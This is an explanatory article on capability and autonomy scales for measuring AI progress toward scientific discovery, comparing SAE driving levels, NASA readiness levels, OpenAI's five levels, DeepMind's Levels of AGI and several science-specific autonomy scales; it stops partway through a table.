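# Capability levels for tracking AI progress toward scientific discovery

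## What a capability level is and what it is meant to measure

A capability level is one step on a scale, sometimes called a ladder, that companies and researchers use to describe how far AI systems have come. Each level has a stated condition that a system has to meet.

Two announcements from September 2026 are typical of how companies use such levels. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Later that month, Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Leading a task means completing most of it from a high-level prompt while people supervise,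 as Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* explains.

Research may be going faster if AI leads a quarter of it, but the announcements don't show that it is. Both describe how research on AI gets done inside one company. OpenAI also cautions that AI research has many potential bottlenecks, so the company expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for how much its researchers use AI and how much code they write.

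### Order without distances

Most capability scales are ordinal, meaning that they put levels in order but don't give the distances between them, like the finishing places in a race. The runner in second place may have finished a tenth of a second behind the winner, or a minute.

Anthropic's figure is based on a scale from 0 to 5 published in _Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. (O\*NET is a database of the tasks that make up American jobs.) At level 0 AI plays no part in a task, at level 4 it leads, and at level 5 it works end to end with little or no human involvement. The numbers only rank the levels. A task at level 4 has met a more demanding condition than a task at level 2, but it is not twice as automated, and nobody has shown that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 3 to 4.

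This limits the arithmetic that anyone can do with levels, because an average depends on the numbers used to label them, and those are arbitrary. Suppose one laboratory rates five of its tasks at level 1 and five at level 5, while a second rates all ten of its tasks at level 3. Both average 3. Renumbering the top level from 5 to 9 keeps the levels in the same order but raises the first laboratory's average to 5, while the second's stays at 3.

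Counts do not have this problem, because the share of tasks at or above a given level does not change under any relabelling that keeps the levels in order. Anthropic's 26% is such a share. People can compare it from month to month as long as the task list, the task weights and the raters' standards stay the same.

### Levels for cars and spacecraft

Engineers used numbered levels long before the current AI companies did. The best-known example is probably the set of six levels for driving automation that SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued in 2014. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts the features of a car by who does which part of the driving:

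- At Level 0 the driver does all of it.
- At Level 1 the system controls either the steering or the speed.
- At Level 2 it controls both, and the driver watches the road.
- At Level 3 it does the whole driving task, but a person has to be ready to take over on request.
- At Level 4 nobody needs to be ready, though the feature works only under set conditions, such as on a motorway or within one city district.
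- At Level 5 those limits fall away.

SAE International lists four purposes for its levels of driving automation: to clarify the driver's role, help settle what a law or standard covers, provide a framework for technical requirements, and give people a stable shorthand. It does not list predicting when cars will drive themselves.

The association is also much stricter about its numbers than many people who quote them. It calls the levels nominal, meaning that they name categories, and says they imply no order of merit, sophistication or deployment. It forbids fractions such as 2.5. A single car can have a Level 2 feature for motorways and a Level 4 feature for parking, so the level applies to the feature in use and not to the car. The levels do have an order in one respect, because the system does more of the driving as the numbers rise.

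The manufacturer assigns a driving automation feature's level based on what it designed the feature to do. SAE International says no complete set of tests could verify the level. A feature designed for Level 5 does not drop to Level 4 just because it encounters one road it cannot handle.

NASA's technology readiness levels are assigned on evidence from trials, whereas SAE's levels depend on design intent. NASA began developing its scale in the 1970s, and the modern version has nine levels. A technology is at level 1 when researchers have observed and reported the basic principles behind it, and at level 9 when the finished system has worked on a real mission. The levels in between cover trials in the laboratory, then in conditions that resemble the intended ones, and then in space. Managers use the levels to judge whether a component is mature enough to build into a spacecraft, and to compare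 the maturity of very different technologies. But a readiness level doesn't indicate how much a component will improve the mission, or how many years a technology at level 4 will need to reach level 9.

### Capability, autonomy and effect on research

SAE's levels measure how work is divided between a person and a machine, while NASA's measure how well a technology has been proven. AI scales also differ in what they measure. Some measure capability, some autonomy, and some the effect of AI on the rate of research, and a single level can mix two of these.

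A system's capability is what it can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one called CORE-Bench, in which an AI model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must rerun everything and confirm that it gets the paper's results. In 2024, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time. Fifteen months later they had saturated the benchmark, meaning that their scores were too close to the maximum for it to show further improvement. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that evaluations meant to stay difficult for years become saturated within months. A capability level defined by a benchmark score can go out of date just as quickly.

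The time horizon is an attempt to measure capability on a scale that does not stop at 100%. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a range of tasks and then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a system completes at a stated success rate. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control* describes the common version, which uses a success rate of 50%. A system with a 50% horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, whether the system itself takes ten minutes or a day. Anthropic reports that METR found a horizon of at least 16 hours for its model Claude Mythos Preview, which was near the limit of what METR could measure with the tasks it had.

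So the time horizon can also hit a ceiling if the tasks aren't long enough. Epoch AI further objects that the tasks used to measure it leave out much of what makes research difficult. Adjusting a small language model, for example, doesn't require coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success.

Autonomy is how much of a task a system does without human direction or correction. It depends partly on capability, since a system that often makes mistakes needs frequent correction. It also depends on how people use the system. If a company requires its staff to approve each step, even a very capable system has low autonomy there. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes capability from autonomy. Its framework for artificial general intelligence (AI with a broad range of abilities) has separate levels for performance,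 generality and autonomy, but none for effect on the rate of research.

To measure that effect, researchers need to know how fast results arrive with AI and how fast they would have arrived without it. They use two ratios, which can differ widely. The labour speed-up is the factor by which AI multiplies the output of research staff when other inputs, such as equipment and computing power, stay the same. The progress speed-up is the factor by which AI raises the rate of research results after accounting for all bottlenecks.

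An AI system can have high capability but low autonomy. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory studies how drug candidates act on nerve cells and can run only one project at a time. Each project takes 20 weeks. The scientists spend 8 weeks choosing compounds, planning the experiment, analysing the data and writing up, and the other 12 waiting for the cells to grow and respond. The laboratory acquires an AI system that outscores specialists on every test of experimental design and data analysis, so its capability is high. But its autonomy is low, because the laboratory's rules allow it only to answer questions and a scientist checks every answer.

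With this help the scientists do their 8 weeks of work in 2. The labour speed-up is 8/2 = 4. The whole project now takes 2 + 12 = 14 weeks, and the progress speed-up is 20/14, or about 1.4.

Suppose the laboratory now drops its rules, and the same system does all of the scientists' work alone in one week. Its autonomy rises from near the bottom of a scale to the top, but the progress speed-up rises only from 1.4 to 20/13, about 1.5. Even if this work took no time at all, the speed-up could not exceed 20/12, about 1.7, because the cells would still need their 12 weeks. If the laboratory instead used a simulation program that had no general ability and was operated by a scientist throughout, but that cut the wait for the cells from 12 weeks to 2, the project would take 10 weeks rather than the original 20, a speed-up of 2.

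AI companies describe a similar pattern in their own work, though they don't measure it in this way. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude came to write so much code at Anthropic that the people who review it became the constraint. The company compares this to Amdahl's law, the computing rule that when one part of a process speeds up, the other parts limit the overall gain. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it counts computing power as another limit.

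AI could have a large effect on research before it becomes highly autonomous. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses a risk report by Anthropic, objects that the company's argument overlooks the possibility of AI substantially accelerating AI research before fully automating it. An autonomy scale that triggers a warning only at its top level could miss that acceleration.

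### Research on AI and science in general

The nerve-cell laboratory is an example from science in general, while the announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic concern AI research, the research and engineering that go into building and improving AI systems. OpenAI says it wants an automated AI researcher that furthers progress on deep learning (training large neural networks) and on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). A system could be excellent at both and still have no way to culture a cell or follow a patient for five years.

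AI research also suits this kind of measurement. Epoch AI divides it into six activities: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building code and datasets, running them, analysing the results and communicating them. Nearly all of this happens on computers, where AI companies can log what their staff and AI systems do. Much of biology, chemistry and medicine leaves no comparable record, which is probably one reason why most figures on AI's part in research come from AI companies. Those figures may not apply to other fields, both because the records are missing and because the work can move at a different pace. The speed of a clinical trial is limited by how fast the disease progresses, whereas a company can start another training run as soon as processors are free.

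The prospect of recursive self-improvement ties AI research to everything else. In the broad sense, AI speeds up the development of later AI, which then speeds up development further. Boston 25 News, in its account of Anthropic's announcement, defines the term more strictly as a model's ability to build its successor autonomously. A company could clearly meet the broad definition, with each model helping its staff finish the next one sooner, and still be some way from meeting the strict one. According to The Business Times, Anthropic said that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work the company had measured.

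If the loop did become strong, other sciences would get better AI systems sooner. How much this sped up research in each science would depend on its own equivalent of the 12-week wait.

### Describing progress and predicting it

An ordinal scale can describe progress if it places today's systems by a rule that other people can check. Predicting progress also requires knowing how long systems take to get from one level to the next and what happens to research once they do, and an ordinal scale provides neither. If a system went from level 1 to level 3 in two years, that would not be a reason to expect level 5 in another two, because the distance from 3 to 5 has no defined size.

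Forecasters therefore tend to work with quantities that have a unit, such as computing power or hours of time horizon. They plot past values and extend the trend line. Epoch AI observes that this method does well enough to count as the state of the art. But it adds that the method favours what is easiest to measure over what people want to know, which is how close AI is to doing AI research. It proposes a list of more than sixty research tasks, each with a rating from 0 to 5, so that forecasters could follow the share of tasks that AI has taken over.

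Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. Even with better raters, some difficulty would remain, because nobody knows which tasks AI has to take over before progress speeds up sharply. Some tasks may disappear. For example, researchers write memos to one another, but AI systems may have other ways to share findings. Epoch AI also acknowledges that future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like present human research. AI research could then accelerate while the ratings of today's tasks stayed the same.

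## OpenAI's five levels and DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Epoch AI rates individual research tasks, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind have scales that grade whole AI systems on their progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) and beyond. Researchers at DeepMind published theirs in November 2023, and the press reported OpenAI's eight months later. Both scales include AI that contributes to science, but neither measures how much it speeds science up.

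### The levels OpenAI showed its staff

Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* reports that OpenAI presented five levels to its employees at an all-hands meeting, which PYMNTS dates to 9 July 2024. Executives and other senior leaders drew up the levels. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI planned to share them with investors and others outside the company. OpenAI considered them a work in progress and might change them after hearing from employees, investors and the board.

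Bloomberg also reproduced an OpenAI document with a definition of a few words for each level. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists these definitions, and Bloomberg's article expands on some of them:

- Level 1, "Chatbots", is AI with conversational language.
- Level 2, "Reasoners", is human-level problem-solving. Bloomberg explains this as doing basic problem-solving tasks as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools to hand.
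- Level 3, "Agents", is systems that can take actions. In Bloomberg's account they can spend several days acting on a user's behalf.
- Level 4, "Innovators", is AI that can aid in invention.
- Level 5, "Organizations", is AI that can do the work of an organization.

OpenAI's executives told staff that the company was at Level 1 and about to reach Level 2. At the same meeting, they demonstrated a research project built on GPT-4 that they thought showed some new skills close to human reasoning. Outsiders could not judge this, because Bloomberg learned of the demonstration from an unnamed person and the spokesperson would say only that OpenAI is always testing new capabilities.

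The reported definitions include no tests, pass marks or dates. For Level 2, someone would have to decide which problems count as basic, which subject the doctorate is in and how often the system has to be right. Level 3 includes a quantity, "several days", but it seems to refer to how long the system runs. By that measure, a system that finished a week of human work in an hour would fall short, while a slow system that achieved little might qualify. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by measuring tasks by how long they take a skilled person.

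Axios suspected that the AI companies were only moving their "hand-waving from one set of words to another", because human-level problem-solving could be as hard to specify as AGI. The scale does not mention AGI, and Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asks whether OpenAI would claim it at Level 4, Level 5 or some unlisted Level 6. The Decoder matched Level 5 to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work, but this was the outlet's own interpretation. The answer had financial consequences because, as Goldman points out, OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence at the time covered only technology from before that point.

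The upper levels might also describe superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people across many fields. No single person can do the work of an organization, so a Level 5 system would do more than any human. Even a Level 2 system would reason as well as someone with a doctorate while working much faster and knowing many more subjects. OpenAI could reply that most organizations do ordinary work, and that an AI could run a small accountancy firm without being brilliant. Level 5 would then include running either that firm or a national laboratory, which are very different achievements for anyone interested in scientific discovery.

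### Aiding invention and inventing

Level 4 is the one about discovery, but sources differ on whether the AI helps someone else invent or does the inventing itself. OpenAI's document describes AI that can "aid in invention", and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI outlines plan for AGI* similarly describes AI that can aid in the invention of new ideas and contribute to human knowledge. But the text of Bloomberg's article describes AI that can come up with new innovations, and The Decoder describes AI that can make new inventions.

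If AI only has to help with invention to qualify for Level 4, it reached that level before OpenAI wrote the scale. By 2021, biologists had AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. AI would also have reached Level 4 before Level 2, which OpenAI had not yet claimed to have reached in July 2024. And it is hard to see what this reading excludes, since a search engine helps inventors too.

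If AI has to produce the invention, the best candidates are much more recent. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report written mostly by DeepMind researchers, list several:

- AI-evolved algorithms for multiplying matrices faster, from 2025.
- A 2026 proof from OpenAI about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.
- Hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI's systems generated in a single batch, many of them written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

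So the two readings give dates at least four years apart. A stricter version of the strong reading might also require that the AI choose the problem itself, or that the invention work outside mathematics, and either condition could make the date even later. A forecast of "Level 4 by 2027" is therefore nearly meaningless unless the forecaster says which reading it uses.

When one of OpenAI's leaders claims that the company has reached a level, outsiders can compare the claim with the published wording, but without pass marks they have no agreed test to repeat. Level 3 is perhaps the easiest to argue for. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2026 project in which AI translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, which resembles the level's description of acting for a user over several days.

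OpenAI has also described its plans without using the five levels. In 2026 chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki set out goals for what they called a "third phase" of the company, according to TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'*. The company's research goals with target dates, the research intern and the automated AI researcher, are more specific than any of the five levels, but they apply only to AI research. An intern that handles tasks lasting a few days would probably qualify as an Agent. It would also be an Innovator on the weak reading, because it helps researchers trying to find something new. Whether it met the strong reading would depend on what it found.

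### DeepMind's grid

DeepMind's scale is much more detailed than OpenAI's. Morris and colleagues began with nine existing ideas of AGI, from Alan Turing's imitation game to a 2023 claim that chatbots were already general intelligences. They drew six principles for a usable definition from the strengths and weaknesses of these ideas.

"Levels of AGI" sets out six principles for defining AGI. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so that nobody has to settle whether the system is conscious or thinks like a person. It should require both generality and performance, because a chatbot that attempts everything but often gets it wrong is only general. It should cover cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but it need not require physical work. A system should qualify by showing that it could do the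 tasks, even if laws or social objections keep people from using it. The tests should resemble real tasks that people value, even where those are harder to score. The definition should mark stages toward AGI rather than a single endpoint, as SAE's levels do for driving automation.

Two of these principles matter especially for science. Physical work is optional, so a system could reach the top of the scale without being able to run a laboratory experiment. A system's level also depends on what it can do, not on whether any scientist uses it.

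The scale itself is a grid. The rows are levels of performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people. The two columns are for generality, the range of tasks on which it performs that well. Narrow systems handle one task or a clearly defined set, and general systems handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. These are the authors' own placements, which they call approximate:

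| Level | Condition | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | no AI involved | calculator software | Mechanical Turk, a service that sends small tasks to people online |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
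| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4, Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet |

A system at the 90th percentile does a task better than 90% of adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, the comparison group includes only adults who are fluent and literate in English.

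A general system gets the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does better on some. "Levels of AGI" rated the leading language models of September 2023 as Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so it placed them at Level 1 overall. It matches most earlier definitions of AGI to Competent AGI and puts the one in OpenAI's charter closer to Virtuoso AGI.

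Performance in a test can differ from performance in use. "Levels of AGI" rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it drew better than most people could. But getting its best results took skill in writing prompts, so the paper said it might be only Competent for most users.

### AlphaFold as superhuman and narrow

AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Morris and colleagues put it at Level 5 because it does this better than the world's top scientists, and in the narrow column because it does nothing else. Genewein and colleagues agree that such a system is not a superintelligence, however good it is in its one domain.

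AlphaFold can be useful to biologists without being able to write an essay or plan an experiment. A biologist who needs a protein's structure can start from a prediction instead of waiting for a laboratory to determine it, and do the rest of the research as before. The simulation program in the nerve-cell laboratory helped in the same way. A science can therefore speed up while every general system remains at Level 1, where they all were in 2023.

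The narrow column is no better at predicting this effect. Stockfish, a chess program, is in the same cell as AlphaFold because it also beats every human at its task, but it does not speed up science because no scientific work is waiting on better chess. The level measures how far a system surpasses people at a task, not how much depends on that task. Surpassing everyone can also be easy if people are bad at the task. A pocket calculator outdoes every human at long division and would be at Level 5 if "Levels of AGI" counted it as AI.

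Progress in the general column might not produce discoveries right away either. A Competent AGI only has to match the median skilled adult on most tasks, and that person has not made a scientific breakthrough. It could still help because people can run many copies of it at once. How much that helped would depend on how much of the research could be divided among many competent assistants.

### Six levels of autonomy

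Axios wrote in 2024 that neither OpenAI's scale nor DeepMind's mentions AI acting without human direction. That is true of the performance levels, but Morris and colleagues have a separate set of levels for autonomy:

- At Level 0 people do everything.
- At Level 1, AI is a tool that automates routine parts of a task, as a grammar checker does.
- At Level 2 it is a consultant with a substantial role, but only when a person calls on it.
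- At Level 3 it is a collaborator, and the two work out goals and tasks together as equals.
- At Level 4 it is an expert that drives the work while a person gives guidance or does some of the parts.
- At Level 5 it is a fully autonomous agent.

"Levels of AGI" argues that better performance and wider generality "unlock" higher autonomy but do not require it. According to the paper, an Emerging AGI would probably be enough for a consultant, whereas a fully autonomous agent would probably require Virtuoso AGI or more.

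"Levels of AGI" gives the use of AI to advance scientific discovery, as in protein folding, as an example of autonomy Level 4. AlphaFold seems to fit Level 2 better, because a biologist uses it like a consultant, choosing the protein, asking for a prediction and deciding what to do with it. On that view, AlphaFold combines the highest performance level with a fairly low autonomy level, and it has still been useful to science.

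### Which tasks, and how many

The grid depends on a list of tasks that, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't exist. They leave open which tasks should count towards generality, what share of them a system has to master and whether some, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory. Without answers, two careful evaluators could put the same system at different levels.

"Levels of AGI" argues that no fixed list could cover everything a general intelligence can do. It proposes a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks. A system would earn a level by passing the great majority of tasks at that level, including the new ones. The paper reasons that any remaining failures would be too unusual to matter in practice. The required share would probably be very high but below 100%, because people aren't good at everything either. Ruling a system out is easier, because an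 evaluator only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

This reply makes it harder to track progress over time. If testers keep adding harder tasks, a system that would have reached Level 2 in 2025 could miss it in 2027, and a chart of levels by year would partly reflect changes to the test.

DeepMind's division of systems into "narrow" and "general" columns is also a problem. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected in 2025 to treating generality as either one or the other. They proposed five levels of generality, based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered. The top level requires all human cognitive tasks across all domains. Intermediate levels would help to describe scientific AI, since a system that can handle most of chemistry but nothing else fits poorly in either of DeepMind's columns.

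*A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), a rival proposal, sets a fixed list of ten domains of intelligence, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognition, and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. It compares AI with a well-educated adult and scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Others can at least repeat the measurement. But each score combines very uneven results. The models do well on knowledge but have severe deficits in storing long-term memories, and a year-long research project may depend heavily on that ability.

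DeepMind has since developed its own measurement plan. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) also uses ten categories, called faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Evaluators would give an AI system and a group of people the same broad set of tasks under the same conditions, then plot where the system falls among the people for each faculty. The tasks would be private so that the system could not have seen the answers in training, and an independent party would check the tasks and the results.

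The plan makes the general column easier to test, but nobody can carry it out yet. Burnell and colleagues show only hypothetical profiles, and they find large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also acknowledge that researchers have not yet shown how each faculty relates to performance on real work.

Creativity, which matters a great deal to discovery, is not one of the ten. A creative result has to be both new and good, and according to the paper, judging quality is subjective and varies by field, especially when the result is entirely new. The paper proposes testing some of the abilities behind creativity instead, such as producing many different ideas. A high score would be encouraging but would not show that any of the ideas were worth pursuing.

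### Percentiles of which people

The choice of comparison group alone can change a system's level. Suppose 40 out of 1,000 adults can prove theorems, and an AI system does better than the other 960 but worse than all 40. Compared with all adults, the system is at the 96th percentile and qualifies as Expert. DeepMind's rule compares it only with people who have the skill, so it ranks below all of them and remains at Level 1.

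Morris and colleagues chose skilled adults as the comparison group, which makes each level more demanding and probably more informative about professional work. It also requires deciding who counts as skilled. For a specialised research task, the group may be a few hundred people, so the 99th percentile would depend on two or three of them.

Burnell and colleagues instead use a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. They want to cover the full range of human ability, which is reasonable for basic faculties such as attention but less suitable for research. A sample of 1,000 such adults would probably include only a few working scientists, so scoring at the 99th percentile might be weak evidence of how a system compares with the people who make discoveries. Burnell and colleagues caution that even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties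 would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample covers everything that people can do.

Genewein and colleagues have already mixed up the two groups. They define AGI as a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks and equate this with "Competent AGI" on the 2023 scale. But Competent AGI requires the median level of skilled adults, which is higher for any task that most people have never learned. They leave aside a detailed discussion of "which humans" and "which tasks" because, they say, intelligence is a continuum and their argument needs only a large difference between AGI and superintelligence. That is fair for their purpose, but anyone dating the arrival of AGI would have to choose a group, because AGI could arrive years earlier if the comparison is with all people rather than skilled adults.

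Tools complicate the comparison further, because people and AI systems both know more with a search engine than without one. Morris and colleagues left open whether the humans in a test should have tools, and suggested that it might depend on the task. Burnell and colleagues now propose testing the whole AI system with its built-in tools and giving people access to the same ones. In OpenAI's reported wording for Level 2, the comparison is instead with a doctorate-holder who has no tools.

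### The floor and the spikes

AI systems tend to be very good at some things and poor at others that people find simple. Researchers call this jaggedness, and it has led DeepMind's researchers to refine what a level on their scale means. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, treat the level as a floor, the general standard that a system maintains, with spikes of higher ability above it. (The Altman here is Dan Altman of DeepMind. The paper gives its authors' opinions and is not company policy.)

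The jaggedness index measures how unevenly a system performs across tasks compared with people. A system that scores x on a task gets a z-score of z = (x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of human scores on that task. The z-scores are capped, for example at plus or minus 3, to limit the effect of extreme results. The index is the standard deviation of the system's z-scores across all tasks, so it is zero if the system has the same z-score on every task.

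In a worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on a mathematics competition where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, giving a z-score of 1.99. On a set of visual puzzles it scored 41%, against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points, giving a z-score of −1.02. With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between the z-scores, or about 1.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's successor, Gemini 3 Pro, had z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, for a lower index of 0.91.

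These numbers are only an illustration of the method, but they also show what happens when the weakest score sets the level. If the two tasks were the entire test and both human groups were suitable for comparison, the weaker score would have risen from about the 16th percentile to about the 68th. The model would have passed the 50th percentile needed for Competent AGI almost entirely by improving at visual puzzles. A mathematician using it would have noticed a much smaller change. If all the gains had been in mathematics instead, the mathematician would have benefited, but the level would not have changed.

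Morris and colleagues similarly argue in their 2026 paper that highly jagged systems could transform some sectors long before any system becomes an AGI, and that tracking only a system's weakest abilities could leave people surprised by its strongest ones. In AI research, one of their examples, writing and running code takes up much of the effort, so a model that excelled at engineering could speed up the work even if it produced few good ideas.

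They add that a general model whose weakest abilities are still at the Emerging level is less likely to have a large effect, because most work also requires a minimum level of memory and planning. AlphaFold has had a large effect without any general ability, probably because biologists plan the research around it. A model that people expect to carry out a project by itself has to remember and plan on its own.

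### A higher bar for superintelligence

DeepMind's researchers have also raised the standard for the top level. On the 2023 grid, artificial superintelligence meant outperforming every individual human at a wide range of tasks. Genewein and colleagues instead compare it with large groups of experts. The least they would accept as a comparison is tens of thousands of well-coordinated specialists working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. A superintelligence would reliably outperform such a group on virtually any task, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

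Fixing the technology at 2010 keeps the human standard from rising as people get better tools. Without a fixed date, a group of humans could, in the extreme case, match a superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer.

Genewein and colleagues compare the size of this group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. Their superintelligence is therefore more demanding than OpenAI's Level 5, which also uses an organization as its standard but doesn't say how large or how capable. The gap between their AGI and their superintelligence is very wide, since their AGI is roughly equal to one median person. A system that worked at expert level on most tasks, but not beyond it, would fall in between. They mention this case and decide that their report needs no finer levels, although such a system might already do a large share of the work in many sciences.

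## Scales for AI's part in a scientific result

To judge a company's claim that AI has made a discovery, readers need to know how much of the work AI did and how much the result matters. A scale of general ability doesn't help much with this. Researchers have proposed scales specifically for science, several of them modelled on SAE's driving levels, but most of these scales grade only autonomy.

### Two meanings of "scientist"

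Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *From Automation to Autonomy*, survey the use of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, across six stages of the scientific method, from observing a problem to refining a conclusion. They sort systems into three levels:

- At Level 1, "Tool", the model does a clearly specified task within one stage, such as summarising papers or writing code to process data. A person checks the output and fits it into the rest of the work.
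- At Level 2, "Analyst", a person sets the goal, supplies the data and judges the findings, while the model manages the steps in between.
- At Level 3, "Scientist", the model takes an open-ended problem through several stages, from forming hypotheses to interpreting results, and may suggest the next question. People intervene very little.

Level 3 is the highest level on this scale, but it does not require full autonomy. The survey discusses existing systems at Level 3 and still lists a research cycle with no human intervention as a future challenge.

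Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents*, also call their top level "scientist" but require more for it. Their scale has four levels:

- At Level 0 there is no AI agent, and scientists use AI models as tools. In one study, scientists used a version of AlphaFold to predict which proteins interact with DONSON, a poorly understood protein, and based a hypothesis about its function on the prediction.
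- At Level 1 the agent is a research assistant. Scientists set the hypothesis and define the tasks. In genetics, the agent might write the code that cleans the data and looks for variants linked to a disease.
- At Level 2 it is a collaborator that helps to refine the hypothesis and chooses its own tasks for testing it. Given the idea that a drug works for only some people with epilepsy, it would use genetic data to predict which ones, then run laboratory studies to confirm the prediction.
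- At Level 3 it is a scientist, with hypotheses that go beyond earlier research and could not be inferred from the literature alone.

Gao and colleagues grade agents on hypothesis, experiment and reasoning, and an agent's lowest grade is its overall level. In April 2024 they found many agents at Level 1 and none at Level 2 or 3.

Gao and colleagues include originality in their scale of autonomy. If an AI system carried out a whole project by itself and confirmed what everyone in the field expected, Zheng and colleagues could call it a scientist, but Gao and colleagues could not because its hypothesis was not new. This requirement makes their top level more impressive but the levels below it harder to interpret. An agent might be rated Level 2 because it needs help or because its ideas are unoriginal.

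### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

In a self-driving laboratory, AI decides which experiments to do next and robots carry them out. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) lists five levels for such laboratories, modelled on SAE's: assisted operation, partial autonomy, conditional autonomy, high autonomy and full autonomy.

Le Houx (2026), in *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments*, sets out a more detailed scale. It is for large shared facilities, such as X-ray and neutron sources, where visiting scientists get an instrument for only 48 to 96 hours:

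- At Level 0, "Manual", a person does everything.
- At Level 1, "Scripted", the system follows fixed instructions and carries on even if the sample has failed.
- At Level 2, "Reflexive", it adjusts such things as focus and alignment in response to simple sensor readings.
- At Level 3, "Heuristic", it compares its measurements with a simulation of the sample and points the instrument at the features that matter, such as notches where a battery particle is likely to fail.
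- At Level 4, "Supervisory", it plans a strategy across many samples, and a person can veto its proposals.
- At Level 5, "Autonomous", it forms hypotheses, runs the experiments and updates its physical model without human intervention.

At Level 3, the system has to read the detector, transfer and interpret the data, and move the instrument within about a tenth of the time in which the sample changes. A crack that grows by 1 micrometre per second, viewed at a resolution of 0.1 micrometres, changes noticeably in 100 milliseconds, so the system has about 10 milliseconds to respond. But sending a single 100-megabyte image over a standard fast network link takes about 80 milliseconds, so the system would drop back to passive Level 1 monitoring. The level depends on the experiment as well as on the AI. If the crack grew ten times more slowly, the limit would be about 100 milliseconds, and the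 same equipment might qualify for Level 3.

Researchers also disagree about which levels count as self-driving. Le Houx reserves the term for Level 5. *Perspectives for self-driving labs in synthetic biology* (2022), which uses a different set of levels, counts Level 3 and above, because at Level 3 the AI starts using the results of each experiment to choose the next one. Two people could therefore count very different numbers of self-driving laboratories in the same year.

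Scientists don't always want a higher level. Le Houx considers Level 5 too risky for a shared national facility, where failures are expensive and experiments vary widely, and prefers Levels 3 and 4. Hung, Yager and colleagues surveyed materials researchers and received 102 responses. Some respondents preferred partial automation to a fully self-driving laboratory for certain uses.

### Autonomy and significance

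A laboratory could reach Level 5 without discovering anything of interest. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by grading mathematical results on two axes, autonomy and significance. The paper, from Google DeepMind, presents Aletheia, an AI agent that writes a proof in ordinary language, then checks and revises it until it accepts the proof or runs out of attempts.

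The autonomy axis has three levels. At level H, people supply the core mathematics, and AI helps with tasks such as literature searches and routine proofs. At level C, people and AI both make essential contributions. At level A, AI generates the core mathematics without essential human intervention, although people may pose the question and write the final paper.

The significance axis runs from 0 to 4. Feng and colleagues graded their own results on both axes. Several concern problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website:

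| Significance | H, primarily human | C, collaboration | A, essentially autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
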